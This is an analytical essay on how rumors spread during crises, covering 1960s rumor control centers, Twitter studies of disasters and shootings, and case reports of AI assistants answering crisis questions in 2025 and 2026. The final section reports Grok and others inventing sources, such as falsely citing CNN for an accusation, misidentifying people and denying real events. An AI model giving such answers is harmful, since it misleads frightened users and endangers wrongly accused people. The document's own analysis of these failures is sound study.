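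The standard reply to vague predictions is more doubtful. Operators were to tell callers that no facts supported the report, that riots were not inevitable and nobody could predict them, that the city was prepared, and that repeating such rumors did the public no good. If callers objected, the operator was to stop discussing the matter, promise to pass on a written report, and end the call. Most of the reply was true, but it could not help anyone judge a particular rumor because every caller with a vague prediction heard the same thing. Staff were also supposed to try to get callers to stop believing a rumor and ask why somebody was spreading it. That approach assumes the rumor is false before anyone has checked, and blanket denials by an AI assistant are likely to fail for the same reason.

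A volunteer at a later center gave a better answer to a question about the future. In 1993, while Los Angeles waited for the verdicts in the federal trial of four police officers accused of beating Rodney King, a city councilwoman's office opened a temporary rumor line. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trying to Keep a Lid on the Rumor Mill*, callers kept asking when the verdicts would arrive. The volunteer, Jean Jauck, said that nobody knew, and she told one caller that the jury had not yet begun deliberating. The caller could use that fact to judge any report that the verdicts were already in.

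### Did the centers prevent riots?

Officials and journalists made large claims for the rumor centers. Time wrote that Chicago's toll in April 1968, which included eleven deaths and 3,965 arrests, might have been far higher without Rumor Central. Detroit, the scene of the worst riot of 1967, stayed relatively quiet after King's death while its rumor center handled 4,294 rumor calls in four days. The local press credited the center with containing the rumors, and the city commission that ran it called such centers "absolutely vital" to a community under tension.

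Neither case shows that a center prevented violence. Chicago had the country's most admired rumor center and a deadly riot in the same week. Detroit was quiet, but Time reported that New York, Cleveland, Los Angeles and Milwaukee were quiet too, and it described Black militants as the most influential peacemakers in all of these cities. Nine months later, Webb published an incomplete list of places that had a center or intended to open one, and none of the other four cities was on it.

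A better test would have compared similar cities with and without centers over the same period. In 1970 an agency of the Justice Department asked an association of police community relations officers to survey rumor centers in 45 major cities. The resulting report acknowledged that the survey had not measured whether the centers worked, but "intuitively concluded" that they were probably worthwhile. *Det(riot)ers* (Pimentel, 2020), an honors thesis based on Detroit's archives, recounts this episode and describes earlier research on the centers. Knopf tested a model of how rumors spread against the racial rumors of the 1960s and the centers' work, while J. Rick Ponting described how the centers operated.

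Pimentel thinks Detroit's center reduced fear and panic in the days after King's assassination. Most callers then had questions the staff could answer. One caller asked about fires on 12th Street and whether a curfew was in force, and learned that the fires were a rumor and the curfew was a precaution. Such answers plausibly calmed people. But the call sheets recorded what people asked and were told, and nobody checked whether callers believed the answers or what they did next.

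### Who called and who did not

Most of the callers were unlikely to have joined a riot. Marks told a national conference in June 1968 that Detroit's calls came mainly from the city's white suburbs. Pimentel found 33 surviving call sheets that gave the caller's name and sex, and 25 of those callers were women. All the women who also gave an address or neighborhood lived in overwhelmingly white suburbs. These sheets cover only a tiny fraction of the thousands of calls, but they agree with Marks's account and with what researchers found elsewhere.

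Gary Alan Fine, a sociologist who has studied rumor and race, gave CityLab two reasons why Black residents of the affected neighborhoods seldom called the rumor centers. People who distrust the government do not call a government telephone line for the truth, and people close to an event often have their own sense of what is going on. The residents relied on neighbors, family and friends instead.

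The first reason supports the prediction that people who distrust the source will not ask an assistant either. The second reason counts against part of another prediction, that people near the danger will ask more than people far away. In Detroit, callers in the suburbs were far from the danger but had little to go on except the rumors. Whether people ask may depend on how worried they are compared with what they can find out for themselves, and someone thirty kilometers away can be very worried and know almost nothing. An AI assistant may also get most of its questions from frightened people at a distance, and those questions would contain little firsthand information.

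The content of the calls fits this explanation. In Detroit's quiet weeks, callers mostly passed on vague predictions. A woman named Harwell reported that a riot would start on July 1. She had heard this from a neighbor, and the story went back through an aunt and a lady in the suburb of Birmingham to that lady's neighbor, who had heard it from her cleaning woman. Several callers had heard that Black militants planned to kill white children.

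KUOW's *Seattle officials feared these rumors would start race riots* quotes similar entries from the log of Seattle's rumor center. One caller reported that a carload of Black people had stared at a woman with her flag out, and another reported only seeing a group of Black people in a suburban neighborhood. The geographer Stephen Young, who studied the Seattle records, told KUOW that the center took white residents' anxieties very seriously even when they were based on invented stories. It gave less attention to Black residents' well-founded fears of police violence.

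### The police on the line

Webb had advised cities to give their rumor centers a separate telephone number, because many residents, especially Black residents, suspected that the police distorted information to protect the city government. Detroit had a separate number, but civilian staff answered it only during office hours on weekdays. Police officers took the calls at night and on weekends, when people had more time to talk and rumors spread more. Callers complained that the officers were abrupt and dismissive, and one said that an officer would not identify himself. An inspector at the Citizen Complaint Bureau wrote to Marks that this arrangement disturbed him. Pimentel thinks it kept Black residents from calling and may have damaged the center's reputation.

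Many centers made the problem worse by also collecting rumors so that officials could predict where trouble would start. Seattle's idea was to send police or welfare workers to areas where rumors were building up. Pimentel calls the centers a form of urban surveillance. A call from someone who only wanted reassurance could therefore send the police to people who had done nothing. In 1993 a woman told the Los Angeles line that two vans, each carrying six to eight Black men, had entered a store's parking lot and that something seemed wrong. A police car went to investigate and found a church group collecting food for the poor. The visit ended harmlessly and corrected the caller's mistake, but the men in the vans had to deal with the police because of it.

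A center outside the city government could avoid some of this. In 1968 Celes King III and Luther Fuller, civil rights activists in the Los Angeles branch of the NAACP, founded a rumor center that Black residents ran for their own community. King said that Black residents did not consider the white press credible. The center's volunteers went to protests, disputes and crime scenes to see for themselves. King judged the center remarkably effective, though as a founder he was not a neutral witness. It closed in 1973 because, King said, the media had by then begun to hire more Black people and government departments were setting up community relations offices.

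Webb seems to have underrated how easily trust is lost. In his report, he quotes the supervisor of Rumor Central, Raymond Siewert, who insisted that "the bald truth, good or bad" was the only way to fight a rumor. But Webb also recommends countering rumors of riots with rumors of peace. His example was New York's mayor, John Lindsay, who covered up violence after King's death and spread the word that the city was quiet. Many observers thought this prevented further rioting. Even if they were right, residents who had seen the violence would have had good reason to doubt the next official who told them that all was calm.

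### Why people stopped calling

Knopf counted at least 97 cities that had tried a rumor center, but most of the centers faded away in the early 1970s. Detroit's records show how quickly calls could drop off. Its center averaged about 206 calls a day in its first ten working days, partly because it was new, but only about 40 by the end of March. After King's assassination, calls rose to a peak of 1,399 on April 7, then fell to about 17 a day from May to July and 1.3 a day from August to the end of the year.

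Short surges interrupted the decline, closely following events. Calls jumped from 52 to 365 in a day in March 1968, when protesters occupied part of a downtown department store. In July a deadly shootout in Cleveland, in another state, brought 122 calls. The next day Detroit's police commissioner confirmed that his department had been warned of a possible disturbance, and calls rose to 250. An official statement can evidently raise questions as well as settle them, especially if it confirms a danger without explaining how serious it is.

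Pimentel attributes part of the decline to the end of a newspaper strike, but the waning of the riots probably mattered more. Detroit's two main newspapers had not appeared since November 1967, and Mayor Jerome Cavanagh had told residents to use the center in their absence. When the papers returned on August 10, 1968, the calls almost stopped, as one would expect if people had been calling because they could not get news elsewhere. However, most of the decline happened during the strike. When Robert Kennedy was assassinated in June, the center received only 69 calls on its busiest day. Centers in other cities also lost their callers without a newspaper strike. Seattle's closed after five years because of falling call numbers and shrinking budgets.

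A service that people need only in emergencies is hard to keep running between them. By October 1969, members of Detroit's commission were complaining that staffing the center disrupted their other work, and by 1970 only two people worked each shift. Baltimore kept its center open until at least 2004, but in 1998 an employee said it received about a dozen calls a day, half of them from people asking about the service itself. AI assistants do not have this difficulty, because people use them every day for other purposes and already have them at hand when an emergency begins.

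### What an operator could do that an assistant cannot

For the person asking, a rumor center works much like an AI assistant. Someone who has heard a frightening report can ask about it in their own words and get an individual answer without revealing their doubts to the neighbors. An assistant can answer thousands of questions at once, while Chicago's callers sometimes waited for hours. But Rumor Central's operators all worked from the same map and blackboard, whereas Grok gave different users contradictory answers about the same airport video.

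The centers had a great advantage over AI assistants, which can find only what somebody has already published. Rumor Central could send a field worker to the street or telephone a resident and ask what she could see from her window. This made "we don't know" a much better answer, because the operator could truthfully add that somebody was checking and then call back with the result. An assistant can search again later, and might send a follow-up message, but it still has to wait for somebody else to go and look.

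According to a later account in Time, a caller told Seattle's rumor center that a gang of young Black men armed with clubs was standing on a street corner, ready for trouble. The center investigated and found a junior baseball team, out of uniform and carrying its bats, waiting for a bus. The caller could not have learned this from a search engine, because nobody publishes reports about a baseball team waiting for a bus.

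## Social media records of disasters and shootings

The staff of a rumor center knew what callers asked, but they could not follow a rumor across the city. From about 2010, researchers came closer to doing that because they could collect millions of public posts from Twitter (now X), timestamped to the minute. In most of their studies, they choose a rumor, pull out the tweets that contain certain keywords, read every distinct tweet, and label it as supporting, denying or questioning the rumor. The counts give some idea of whether a large online crowd corrects its own mistakes, as Caplow's soldiers did, and how long that takes.

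### Chile, 2010: a crowd that seemed to filter the news

At 3:34 a.m. on February 27, 2010, an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck off the coast of Chile, and a tsunami reached the shore minutes later. Nearly 560 people died. In *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete examine 4.7 million tweets from the first four days. They chose seven claims that reliable sources later confirmed and seven that proved false, and labelled between 42 and 700 distinct tweets about each.

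Users denied or questioned the false claims far more often than the true ones. Of the tweets that took a position on a true claim or asked about it, 97.1 percent affirmed it, 0.3 percent denied it and 2.6 percent questioned it. For the false claims, 32.3 percent affirmed, 53.8 percent denied and 13.9 percent questioned. *Veracity of Tweets during a Major Crisis* (2010), a post on the crisis-mapping blog iRevolutions, quotes the researchers' original conclusion that the Twitter community "works like a collaborative filter of information". If that held generally, an AI assistant could judge a new claim by counting how many people dispute it.

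The result depends heavily on one rumor, though. A false tsunami warning for Valparaíso accounts for 605 of the 836 denials. Users affirmed the other six false claims in 52 percent of the tweets and denied them in 26 percent. A false report of looting in parts of Santiago drew 218 affirmations and two denials, perhaps because looters really had emptied a supermarket in Concepción. The counts also cover all four days, so some users who denied a rumor may have been repeating an official correction.

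One of the true claims was that a tsunami had hit the towns of Iloca and Duao. Twitter users reported this early on, while the government at first ignored it. The researchers found 140 tweets affirming the report and none denying it. An assistant that rejected every claim that officials had not confirmed would have told people that one of the most destructive parts of the disaster had not happened.

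Castillo and colleagues also trained software to judge the credibility of news topics from signals such as question marks, links and how many followers the posters had. Using all the signals, their best method agreed with human raters on 62 percent of topics, compared with 53 percent for calling every topic credible. These were ordinary English-language topics rather than crisis rumors, and the software was an early attempt. Still, the signals of doubt that looked clear in the Chilean averages were not much help in judging a single topic.

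### Boston, 2013: many more rumors than corrections

On April 15, 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured 264. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) examined 10.6 million tweets from the following six days to see whether the crowd corrected itself. It traced three false rumors and compared the number of tweets spreading each one with the number correcting it.

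The largest rumor was that an eight-year-old girl had died while running the marathon. It began with a true NBC News report that an eight-year-old spectator had died, then changed much as the stories in Allport and Postman's experiments did. About 45 minutes after the report, a Twitter user wrote that the victim was a girl who had been running, and within minutes another user deliberately added a misleading picture of a girl in a race. The rumor was spread by 90,668 tweets and corrected by 2,046, a ratio of 44 to 1. Corrections peaked in roughly the same hour as the rumor, so some people reacted quickly, but the rumor kept circulating at a low level after the corrections had faded.

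The second rumor claimed that the US government had staged the attack. Tweets spreading it outnumbered corrections 18 to 1 (3,793 to 212). The people posting corrections criticized the speculation but did not talk to the people speculating, and the rumor returned even after the police had caught the bombers. The two groups resemble the camps that Donovan described among people discussing Paul McCartney's supposed death. More evidence did not end the rumor, because its believers thought the government had manufactured the evidence.

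The third rumor accused an innocent man. On the afternoon of April 18, the FBI published grainy pictures of two suspects. Some Twitter users said one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month, and Reddit users took up the idea. For hours, only one to three tweets a minute linked Tripathi to the bombing. Then, shortly before 3 a.m., two users wrote that the Boston police had identified the suspects as Tripathi and a man named Mike Mulugeta. One of them cited the police scanner, a receiver that lets the public listen to police radio.

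Both names were wrong, but many people and some news organizations repeated the claim within minutes. The number of false tweets in ten minutes jumped from 40 to 4,690. At about 6:40 a.m., the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Tripathi, whose body was found on April 23, had died weeks before the bombing.

The crowd corrected this rumor best, with about five false tweets for every correction. Corrections had begun to overtake the false tweets before the FBI's announcement, although gaps in the data make the timing uncertain. But many of the 4,485 corrections came from people discussing the lessons of the affair after the accusation had died out, so they improved the ratio but came too late to protect Tripathi's family.

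The Boston ratios look much worse than the Chilean ones partly because researchers counted every retweet (a copy that one user forwards to others) in Boston but counted each distinct tweet only once in Chile. *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015) reports that the 93,353 tweets collected for the story of the girl contained only 3,275 distinct ones, so each appeared about 28 times on average. Counting distinct tweets better measures how many people thought of an objection themselves, but counting retweets better measures what readers see, including an assistant searching the platform.

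### How people hedge online, and when they stop

The first Boston study had no separate category for tweets that passed a rumor on with some doubt. Starbird, Spiro and colleagues examined these tweets in *Could This Be True?*, which covered six rumors, three from Boston and three from a December 2014 siege in Sydney, where a gunman held 18 people hostage in a café for 16 hours. He and two hostages died.

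The researchers distinguished two ways of expressing uncertainty. People use "shields" to protect themselves in case a claim proves false, either by crediting it to somebody else ("reports state", "apparently") or by marking it as doubtful ("possibly", "unconfirmed"). They engage in "milling", a term from older research on crowds, when they work on the story together by proposing explanations, raising doubts and asking questions. Tweets that support or deny the rumor can also express uncertainty, so the last column of this table overlaps with the two before it.

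| Rumor | Outcome | Tweets | Supporting | Denying | Expressing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Boston spectator had planned to propose to a runner, who was killed or hurt | False | 3,146 | 79% | 16% | 2% |
| US government agents bombed the marathon | False | 3,568 | 92% | 4% | 43% |
| Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | False | 27,934 | 82% | 16% | 12% |
| A Sydney hostage had spoken to the radio host Ray Hadley | True | 2,679 | 97% | 1% | 23% |
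| Police were raiding homes in the suburb of Lakemba | False | 1,338 | 38% | 61% | 11% |
| The Sydney gunman was wearing a bomb | False | 2,583 | 71% | 3% | 23% |

People hedged the true rumor about ten times as often as the false story of the marriage proposal. Hadley had a reputation for spreading rumors, which gave users a reason to be careful. The proposal story circulated as a sad fact, often with a photograph of a man beside an injured woman. Maddock and colleagues traced the picture to the Boston Globe, which had captioned it only as a man comforting a victim. The amount of hedging seems to reflect the kind of story and what people thought of its source. It would have misled anyone who used it to decide which story was true.

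Hedging may be more useful as a sign that a question is still open. Of the first 780 tweets about Tripathi, only 18 denied the accusation, but most expressed some uncertainty. An assistant that detected this uncertainty could have reported that people were speculating about a missing student and that no authority had named him. Starbird and colleagues suggest that software could use expressions of uncertainty to detect rumors earlier than denials would allow, although this method would have missed the proposal story.

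People hedged less as the rumors spread. Before the tweet about the police scanner, 72 percent of tweets about Tripathi expressed uncertainty, and afterwards only 13 percent did. The rumor about a bomb in Sydney grew out of a journalist's report that a man with a backpack had entered the café. In one early hour, 61 percent of the tweets about explosives expressed uncertainty, but in a later wave only 10 percent did (38 of 378).

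This resembles levelling, but forgetting cannot explain the change in the Tripathi case. People became certain because they thought the police had named him. This complicates the prediction about AI answers. An assistant might preserve every hedge in the posts it retrieved at 3 a.m. and still accuse Tripathi without any doubt, since most of the posts no longer had one. To avoid this, it would have to look for the police statement itself and notice that none existed.

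The hedges that remained also became less informative. Words such as "apparently" and "reportedly" rose from under 2 percent to 18 percent of the uncertain tweets about Tripathi, while words such as "possible" became rarer. Readers who see "apparently" in a tweet, or "reportedly" in an assistant's answer, can tell that the claim came from somewhere else but not whether anybody has checked it.

About a third of the uncertain tweets contained leading questions, such as "Sunil Tripathi: one of the marathon bombing suspects?" Without the question mark, this would be an accusation. Someone who asks an assistant such a question supplies both the name and the crime, so a search for those words will mostly find posts that link the two.

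### What a denial from an official account can do

The Lakemba rumor began at 11:29 a.m. on the first day of the siege, when a Twitter user credited Hadley with a report that police were raiding homes in the largely Muslim suburb. Andrews, Fichet and colleagues found in *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians* that copies of five tweets made up 65 percent of the tweets supporting the rumor. Australian television news services posted three of the five. In fact, 20 police officers were touring a mosque on a visit arranged before the siege.

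At 11:55 a user with contacts in Lakemba gave the correct explanation. At 12:19 a reporter for the broadcaster ABC wrote that the police and local people had told him there were no raids. The Australian Federal Police published their denial only at 12:50, 81 minutes after the first tweet. At 12:51 users were posting 62 denials a minute, nearly all copies of the police statement.

Judged by the ratio of denials to support, the correction of the Lakemba rumor was the most successful of these, but hardly anyone was still spreading the rumor when the police denied it. From 12:30 to 12:45, fewer than four tweets a minute had supported it. Andrews and colleagues think the denial may have prevented a revival, which is possible but cannot be observed. Spiro and Starbird caution in Issues in Science and Technology that a denial may not be worth the attention it draws to a rumor that is likely to die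 out anyway.

The message at 11:55 was far more useful to a frightened resident of Lakemba than the one at 12:50, but it was hard to recognize as correct. At noon, several established news accounts were reporting raids, and an individual with unnamed sources was contradicting them. An assistant that gives more weight to established outlets would have accepted the false reports, and so would most careful readers.

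In the other case Andrews and colleagues studied, the official account posted while the rumor was still near its peak. On January 10, 2015, a flight-tracking website showed a plane from the Canadian airline WestJet transmitting 7500, the standard code for a hijacking. The first tweet about it appeared at 4:13 p.m. Five minutes later, the site's own account posted the news but warned that it was unconfirmed and could be a mistake. By 4:45, users were posting about 400 tweets a minute supporting the rumor.

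WestJet had nobody on duty for social media that Saturday evening, but an employee saw the rumor at home. The plane was about to land, so the staff could not contact the crew. They decided to post what they were almost sure of rather than wait about five minutes for confirmation. At 4:53 the airline wrote that air traffic control had confirmed the plane was sending a normal code, and that it expected the plane to land shortly. Denials rose from fewer than ten a minute at 4:45 to more than 500 at 4:55, while support for the rumor fell and did not recover.

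This was the fastest and most effective correction among the thirteen crisis rumors the research group had studied. It fits the prediction that an answer dampens a rumor when the answer adds checkable information from a trusted source. WestJet named air traffic control as its source and mentioned a landing that anyone could soon look up. Supporting tweets might have fallen somewhat without the correction, because they had begun to decline at about the time the denials took off. The airline also took a risk by issuing a flat denial based on almost confirmed information. If that information had been wrong, the denial would have told passengers' families that a real hijacking was a rumor.

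People shared the airline's denial much more readily than corrections from accounts that had spread the rumor. Three of those accounts, including the flight-tracking site's, later corrected themselves. Users retweeted their original claims 3,146 times and their corrections 908 times. Andrews and colleagues suggest that these accounts attracted less attention after WestJet denied the rumor. Whatever the reason, someone searching for the flight that evening would have found many more copies of the original claims than of the corrections.

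### When officials have little to say

On the night of May 4, 2013, a freight train derailed at Wetteren in Belgium, exploded, and released a cloud of the toxic gas acrylonitrile. The authorities had no information they considered certain enough to publish. Andrews and colleagues cite the disaster researcher David Alexander's account that people gathered online to work out what the accident meant for them. The picture they produced was "distorted, inaccurate and alarmist".

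The law of rumor predicts this when the danger is great and the evidence unclear, but this is only an anecdote. Alexander's account, as Andrews and colleagues relate it, gives no count of true and false posts, and there was no similar accident with prompt announcements for comparison. Even without knowing more, the authorities might have done better by announcing what they were measuring and when they expected a result, much as Chicago's operators told callers that somebody was checking.

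An assistant asked about the gas that night would have found little except the crowd's guesses, and summarizing them would have made them look like a report. An honest answer would have separated the few established facts, such as the derailment, from the many claims about its consequences, and said that officials had not yet published any findings.

Officials can also decline to confirm a claim that is true. When a journalist asked about the claim, which was correct, that a hostage had spoken to Ray Hadley, a spokeswoman for the New South Wales police refused to confirm it and said that Hadley could claim it if he wanted to. A short answer could easily misreport her reply as a denial.

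Spiro and Starbird argue in Issues in Science and Technology that rumors can be especially valuable when official sources have an incentive to hide something, such as an energy company concealing pollution. An assistant that treated the company's silence as evidence against the rumor would help the company conceal the pollution.

### How well crowds correct themselves

Crowds sometimes spread claims that many of their members could correct from their own knowledge. First Draft's *Too little too late* lists several false claims that circulated after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015. One was that the Eiffel Tower's lights had been turned off as a mark of respect, although they go off every night at 1 a.m. Users also shared a photograph supposedly taken at the concert inside the Bataclan, the hall that gunmen had attacked. It came from the same band's show in Dublin the night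 before.

Old reports can keep spreading on social media after their source has updated them. In January 2015 an armed man entered a television newsroom, and about 1.5 million viewers feared a repeat of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo three weeks earlier. Jong's *Self-correcting mechanisms and echo-effects in social media* analyzes 58,931 tweets from the following six hours. Two rumors started when people took jokes seriously. Users also kept passing on older tweets after the same source had published new facts. An assistant that retrieves one of these outdated tweets could quote a reliable newsroom correctly and still be wrong, unless it also checks the time and looks for a later update.

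Few people who spread false rumors on social media correct themselves. Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods* reports a study of four false rumors from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Boston bombing. Between 86 and 91 percent of active users spread the falsehoods, and nearly as many did nothing to correct them. Correction may be no more common in politics, where there are lasting camps. *Political rumoring on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election* (Shin, Jian and colleagues, 2016) examined 330,538 tweets about election rumors and found that Twitter users seldom corrected the rumors.

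Some people delete a false post instead. Research reported by the University of Rochester found that people were more likely to withdraw misleading posts when X publicly displayed a Community Note beneath them. Deleting a post stops that copy from spreading, but it doesn't inform people who have already read it. It also leaves the record incomplete. One of the five tweets that drove the Lakemba rumor, from a Sky News broadcaster, had disappeared by the time Andrews and colleagues wrote about the case.

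The belief that crowds correct their own mistakes combines two claims. These records mostly support the first, that somebody usually notices the mistake early. Corrections often appeared within an hour or so, and in Lakemba the right explanation took 26 minutes. The evidence is much weaker for the second, that the correction then prevails. Corrections prevailed when an organization with direct knowledge spoke, as WestJet did, or when the rumor was already fading, as in Lakemba. They failed when they reached only people who already agreed with them, as with the theory that the government had bombed the marathon.

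A public AI reply could help with the second problem, since the assistant can keep repeating a good correction under thousands of posts. It could do as much harm by repeating a bad one. The outcome depends mainly on whether the assistant can identify people with accurate information, such as the person in Lakemba who knew about the mosque visit, and none of the signals in these studies would have reliably identified that person.

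### What posts cannot show

The 44 to 1 ratio for the story of the girl counts posts, not the people who believed or doubted it. Arif, Shanahan and colleagues argue in *How Information Snowballs* that researchers should consider how many people a rumor reached as well as how many posts it produced. The flight-tracking site had about 180,000 followers when it tweeted about WestJet. A hundred people with 50 followers each would have produced a hundred times as many tweets but reached at most 5,000 followers. Corrections from widely followed accounts may need fewer posts than rumors to reach the same number of people, so post counts can understate their reach.

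Most readers leave no trace in the data. Someone who doubted the accusation against Tripathi and decided not to share it does not appear, and neither does someone who believed it and said nothing. *Online Silence* examines why people do not challenge false posts and treats their silence as a form of self-censorship, in which they think something should be said but do not say it. A crowd can therefore be more skeptical than its posts suggest, and readers who see only the posts have no way of knowing this.

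Collections of public tweets also leave out private conversations, such as those people must have had with relatives and colleagues during the siege in Sydney. Since then, people may have moved many of the questions they once asked in public into private chats with AI assistants. If so, the share of public posts that question a rumor could fall even if people have become no more gullible, and comparisons between 2013 and today would be misleading.

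Researchers also can't tell from posts what readers believe, so they need experiments such as those in *The Power of the Crowd*, by Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues. Corrections from other users made people rate false news as less accurate, but mistaken corrections also made them doubt true news. The researchers found signs that people were influenced by what they had read most recently rather than by weighing the arguments carefully. An early, mistaken denial of the tsunami in Iloca could therefore have done real damage, even if only a few people had posted it.

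Finally, these collections seldom record who was in danger. The researchers in Chile had no reliable locations, so they selected tweets by time zone and keyword, which mixed people in the damaged areas with people following the news from far away. Callers to Detroit's rumor center were similarly mixed. Without locations, researchers cannot tell from a surge of tweets about a shooting whether the people nearest to it were asking for news, supplying it, or hiding with their phones off.

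## Case reports: what AI assistants told people in crises of 2025 and 2026

Unlike most people who wondered in 2013 whether Sunil Tripathi was one of the Boston Marathon bombers, X users who tag Grok leave a record of their question and the answer. Journalists, fact-checkers and researchers have collected many of these exchanges from wars, shootings and a tsunami warning, and have put their own questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants. Their reports show how particular answers went wrong and sometimes why.

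These case reports can't show how often AI assistants get answers wrong, because reporters write about striking failures and rarely about correct answers. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions about an attack and gets 100 wrong. A reporter could fill an article with those mistakes, and the article would look much the same if the assistant had got 5,000 wrong.

Grok dominates the reports partly because anyone can search its public replies, while a bad answer in a private chat becomes public only if the user shares it. But Grok also had the most listed mistakes when Full Fact questioned several assistants itself. From February 2026, it asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims. Of the 33 mistakes it lists from this stage of its trial, 23 involved Grok and nine involved ChatGPT.

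The largest collection of answers comes from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. DFRLab gathered about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish from June 12 to 15. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to classify nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification, so checking claims was a major use of Grok during the war. DFRLab's findings on accuracy come only from replies about a few viral posts and accounts, including the fake airport video. Those posts were probably harder to judge than the average question.

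### Repeating a rumor and vouching for it

On the evening of December 14, 2025, gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. The bystander who wrestled a gun from one of them was Ahmed al Ahmed, a tobacco store owner, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025). Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* reports that posts on Facebook and X credited a man called Edward Crabtree. Grok also misidentified the bystander, describing him in one post as a 43-year-old IT professional, according to ARY News' *Grok falsely identifies hero of Bondi Beach shooting* (2025).

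Until officials publicly named Ahmed, Grok could have said that a bystander had disarmed one of the attackers and that nobody had confirmed his name. Much of the correction came from users. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* dates Grok's first false answer to early Monday morning and reports that its answers gradually became more truthful after users repeatedly corrected it.

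Naming the wrong person is more dangerous when that person is accused of a killing. In September 2025 a gunman shot dead the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. While the gunman was still at large, Grok wrote that news outlets had identified him as Michael Mallinson, a registered Democrat from Utah. Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*. Social media users also accused him in thousands of posts, and it is unclear whether Grok took the name from such posts or helped to start them.

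Grok made the accusation more believable by wrongly attributing it to CNN and the New York Times. Tweets about Tripathi lost most of their hedges once somebody wrote that the police had named him, and falsely citing two major news organizations could have the same effect. An assistant could easily catch this mistake by looking for the reports before citing them, because it would find none if neither outlet had published Mallinson's name.

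Assistants also confirm rumors spread through videos. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired missiles at Israel. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* describes a widely shared video in which missiles fell in a regular pattern, like rain, and made no sound when they hit. Both details suggested that the video was made with AI, but Grok told users that it showed real Iranian strikes on Israel. Accurate news coverage of the real strikes could make the footage seem genuine, as it had with the fake video of collapsing buildings in June 2025.

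On November 18, 2026, a Houthi attack damaged the Public Investment Fund Tower in Riyadh. The next day an X user posted a video of the supposed damage and asked Grok whether the attack was confirmed or AI-generated. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026), Reuters and other outlets had reported the attack, but the video carried an invisible watermark showing that someone had made or edited it with Google's AI. Lead Stories does not record Grok's answer. A good answer had to treat the attack and the video separately, because "confirmed" would have lent support to a fake video and "AI-generated" would have suggested that a real attack had not happened.

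### Adding false details

AI assistants sometimes fill gaps in a story, as the people in Allport and Postman's experiments did, but with details that look like the results of research. When Full Fact asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, Grok said it showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said, also wrongly, that the video matched footage the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted on October 26, 2024, of a fire in a residential building on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv.

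ChatGPT's answer would have dampened the rumor of a missile attack, but it replaced one false account with another. A user who saw the outlet, date and street would reasonably assume somebody had traced the video. Others could check this account if the user passed it on, but most would probably see no reason to.

National Public Radio (NPR) got similar answers during the June 2025 war, according to MPR News. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that an image did not come from the current conflict, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. Anthropic's Claude said that it could not authenticate the image. This did less to counter the rumor, since it left open whether the image was real, but it did not give the user a false origin to pass on.

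Grok even misread the words in an image. Accounts that supported the Iranian government circulated an AI-generated image of a missile, to which someone had added a dedication to the victims of "Epstein Island". When users asked Grok to read the inscription, it answered "Death to Israel". This looks like what Allport and Postman called assimilation, because Grok's version is a far more familiar Iranian slogan. A single answer can't show what caused the mistake, but Grok needed only the image to read the words correctly.

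In the Bondi case, Grok wrongly identified a picture of Ahmed as an Israeli man whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that Grok cited CNN and other credible media for the claim. Unlike the false names for the hero, the claim does not seem to have been a rumor people were already spreading, so someone trying to trace it to an eyewitness or an earlier post might find no source other than Grok.

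### Denying events that had happened

An assistant can also be too skeptical. When users asked about authentic video of Kirk's shooting, Grok called it a "meme edit" that added effects to a debate for comedy. "No actual harm; he's fine and active as ever," it wrote. The Star does not report how long after the shooting Grok wrote this. In the first minutes, people who were not there could hardly have known how badly Kirk was hurt. Grok could have said then that a video appeared to show a shooting and that it had found no confirmation, but it needed evidence to say that Kirk was fine.

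A day after Kirk was killed, when his death had been headline news around the world, the AI company Perplexity's chatbot account on X stated that he had never been shot and was "still alive". By then, a single news search would have shown that he was dead.

In the early hours of January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Donald Trump announced the capture, and American and Venezuelan officials confirmed it, according to Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026). Hours after the raid, Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity said that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question, and that any sensational claims the user was seeing probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

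Wired called such answers expected behavior because the training data for the version of ChatGPT it used ended in September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (CJR, 2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disagrees. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, although OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

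The Tow Center concludes that the assistants failed to use their search tools. Searching takes time and computing power, so the companies use an automated system to decide whether a question needs a search, and they do not disclose how the system works. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore devoted fewer resources to it. The Tow Center's explanation fits the evidence better than Wired's, because ChatGPT should have made the error both times if old training data were enough to cause it. However, the Tow Center repeated only one question, and more coverage was available by January 5.

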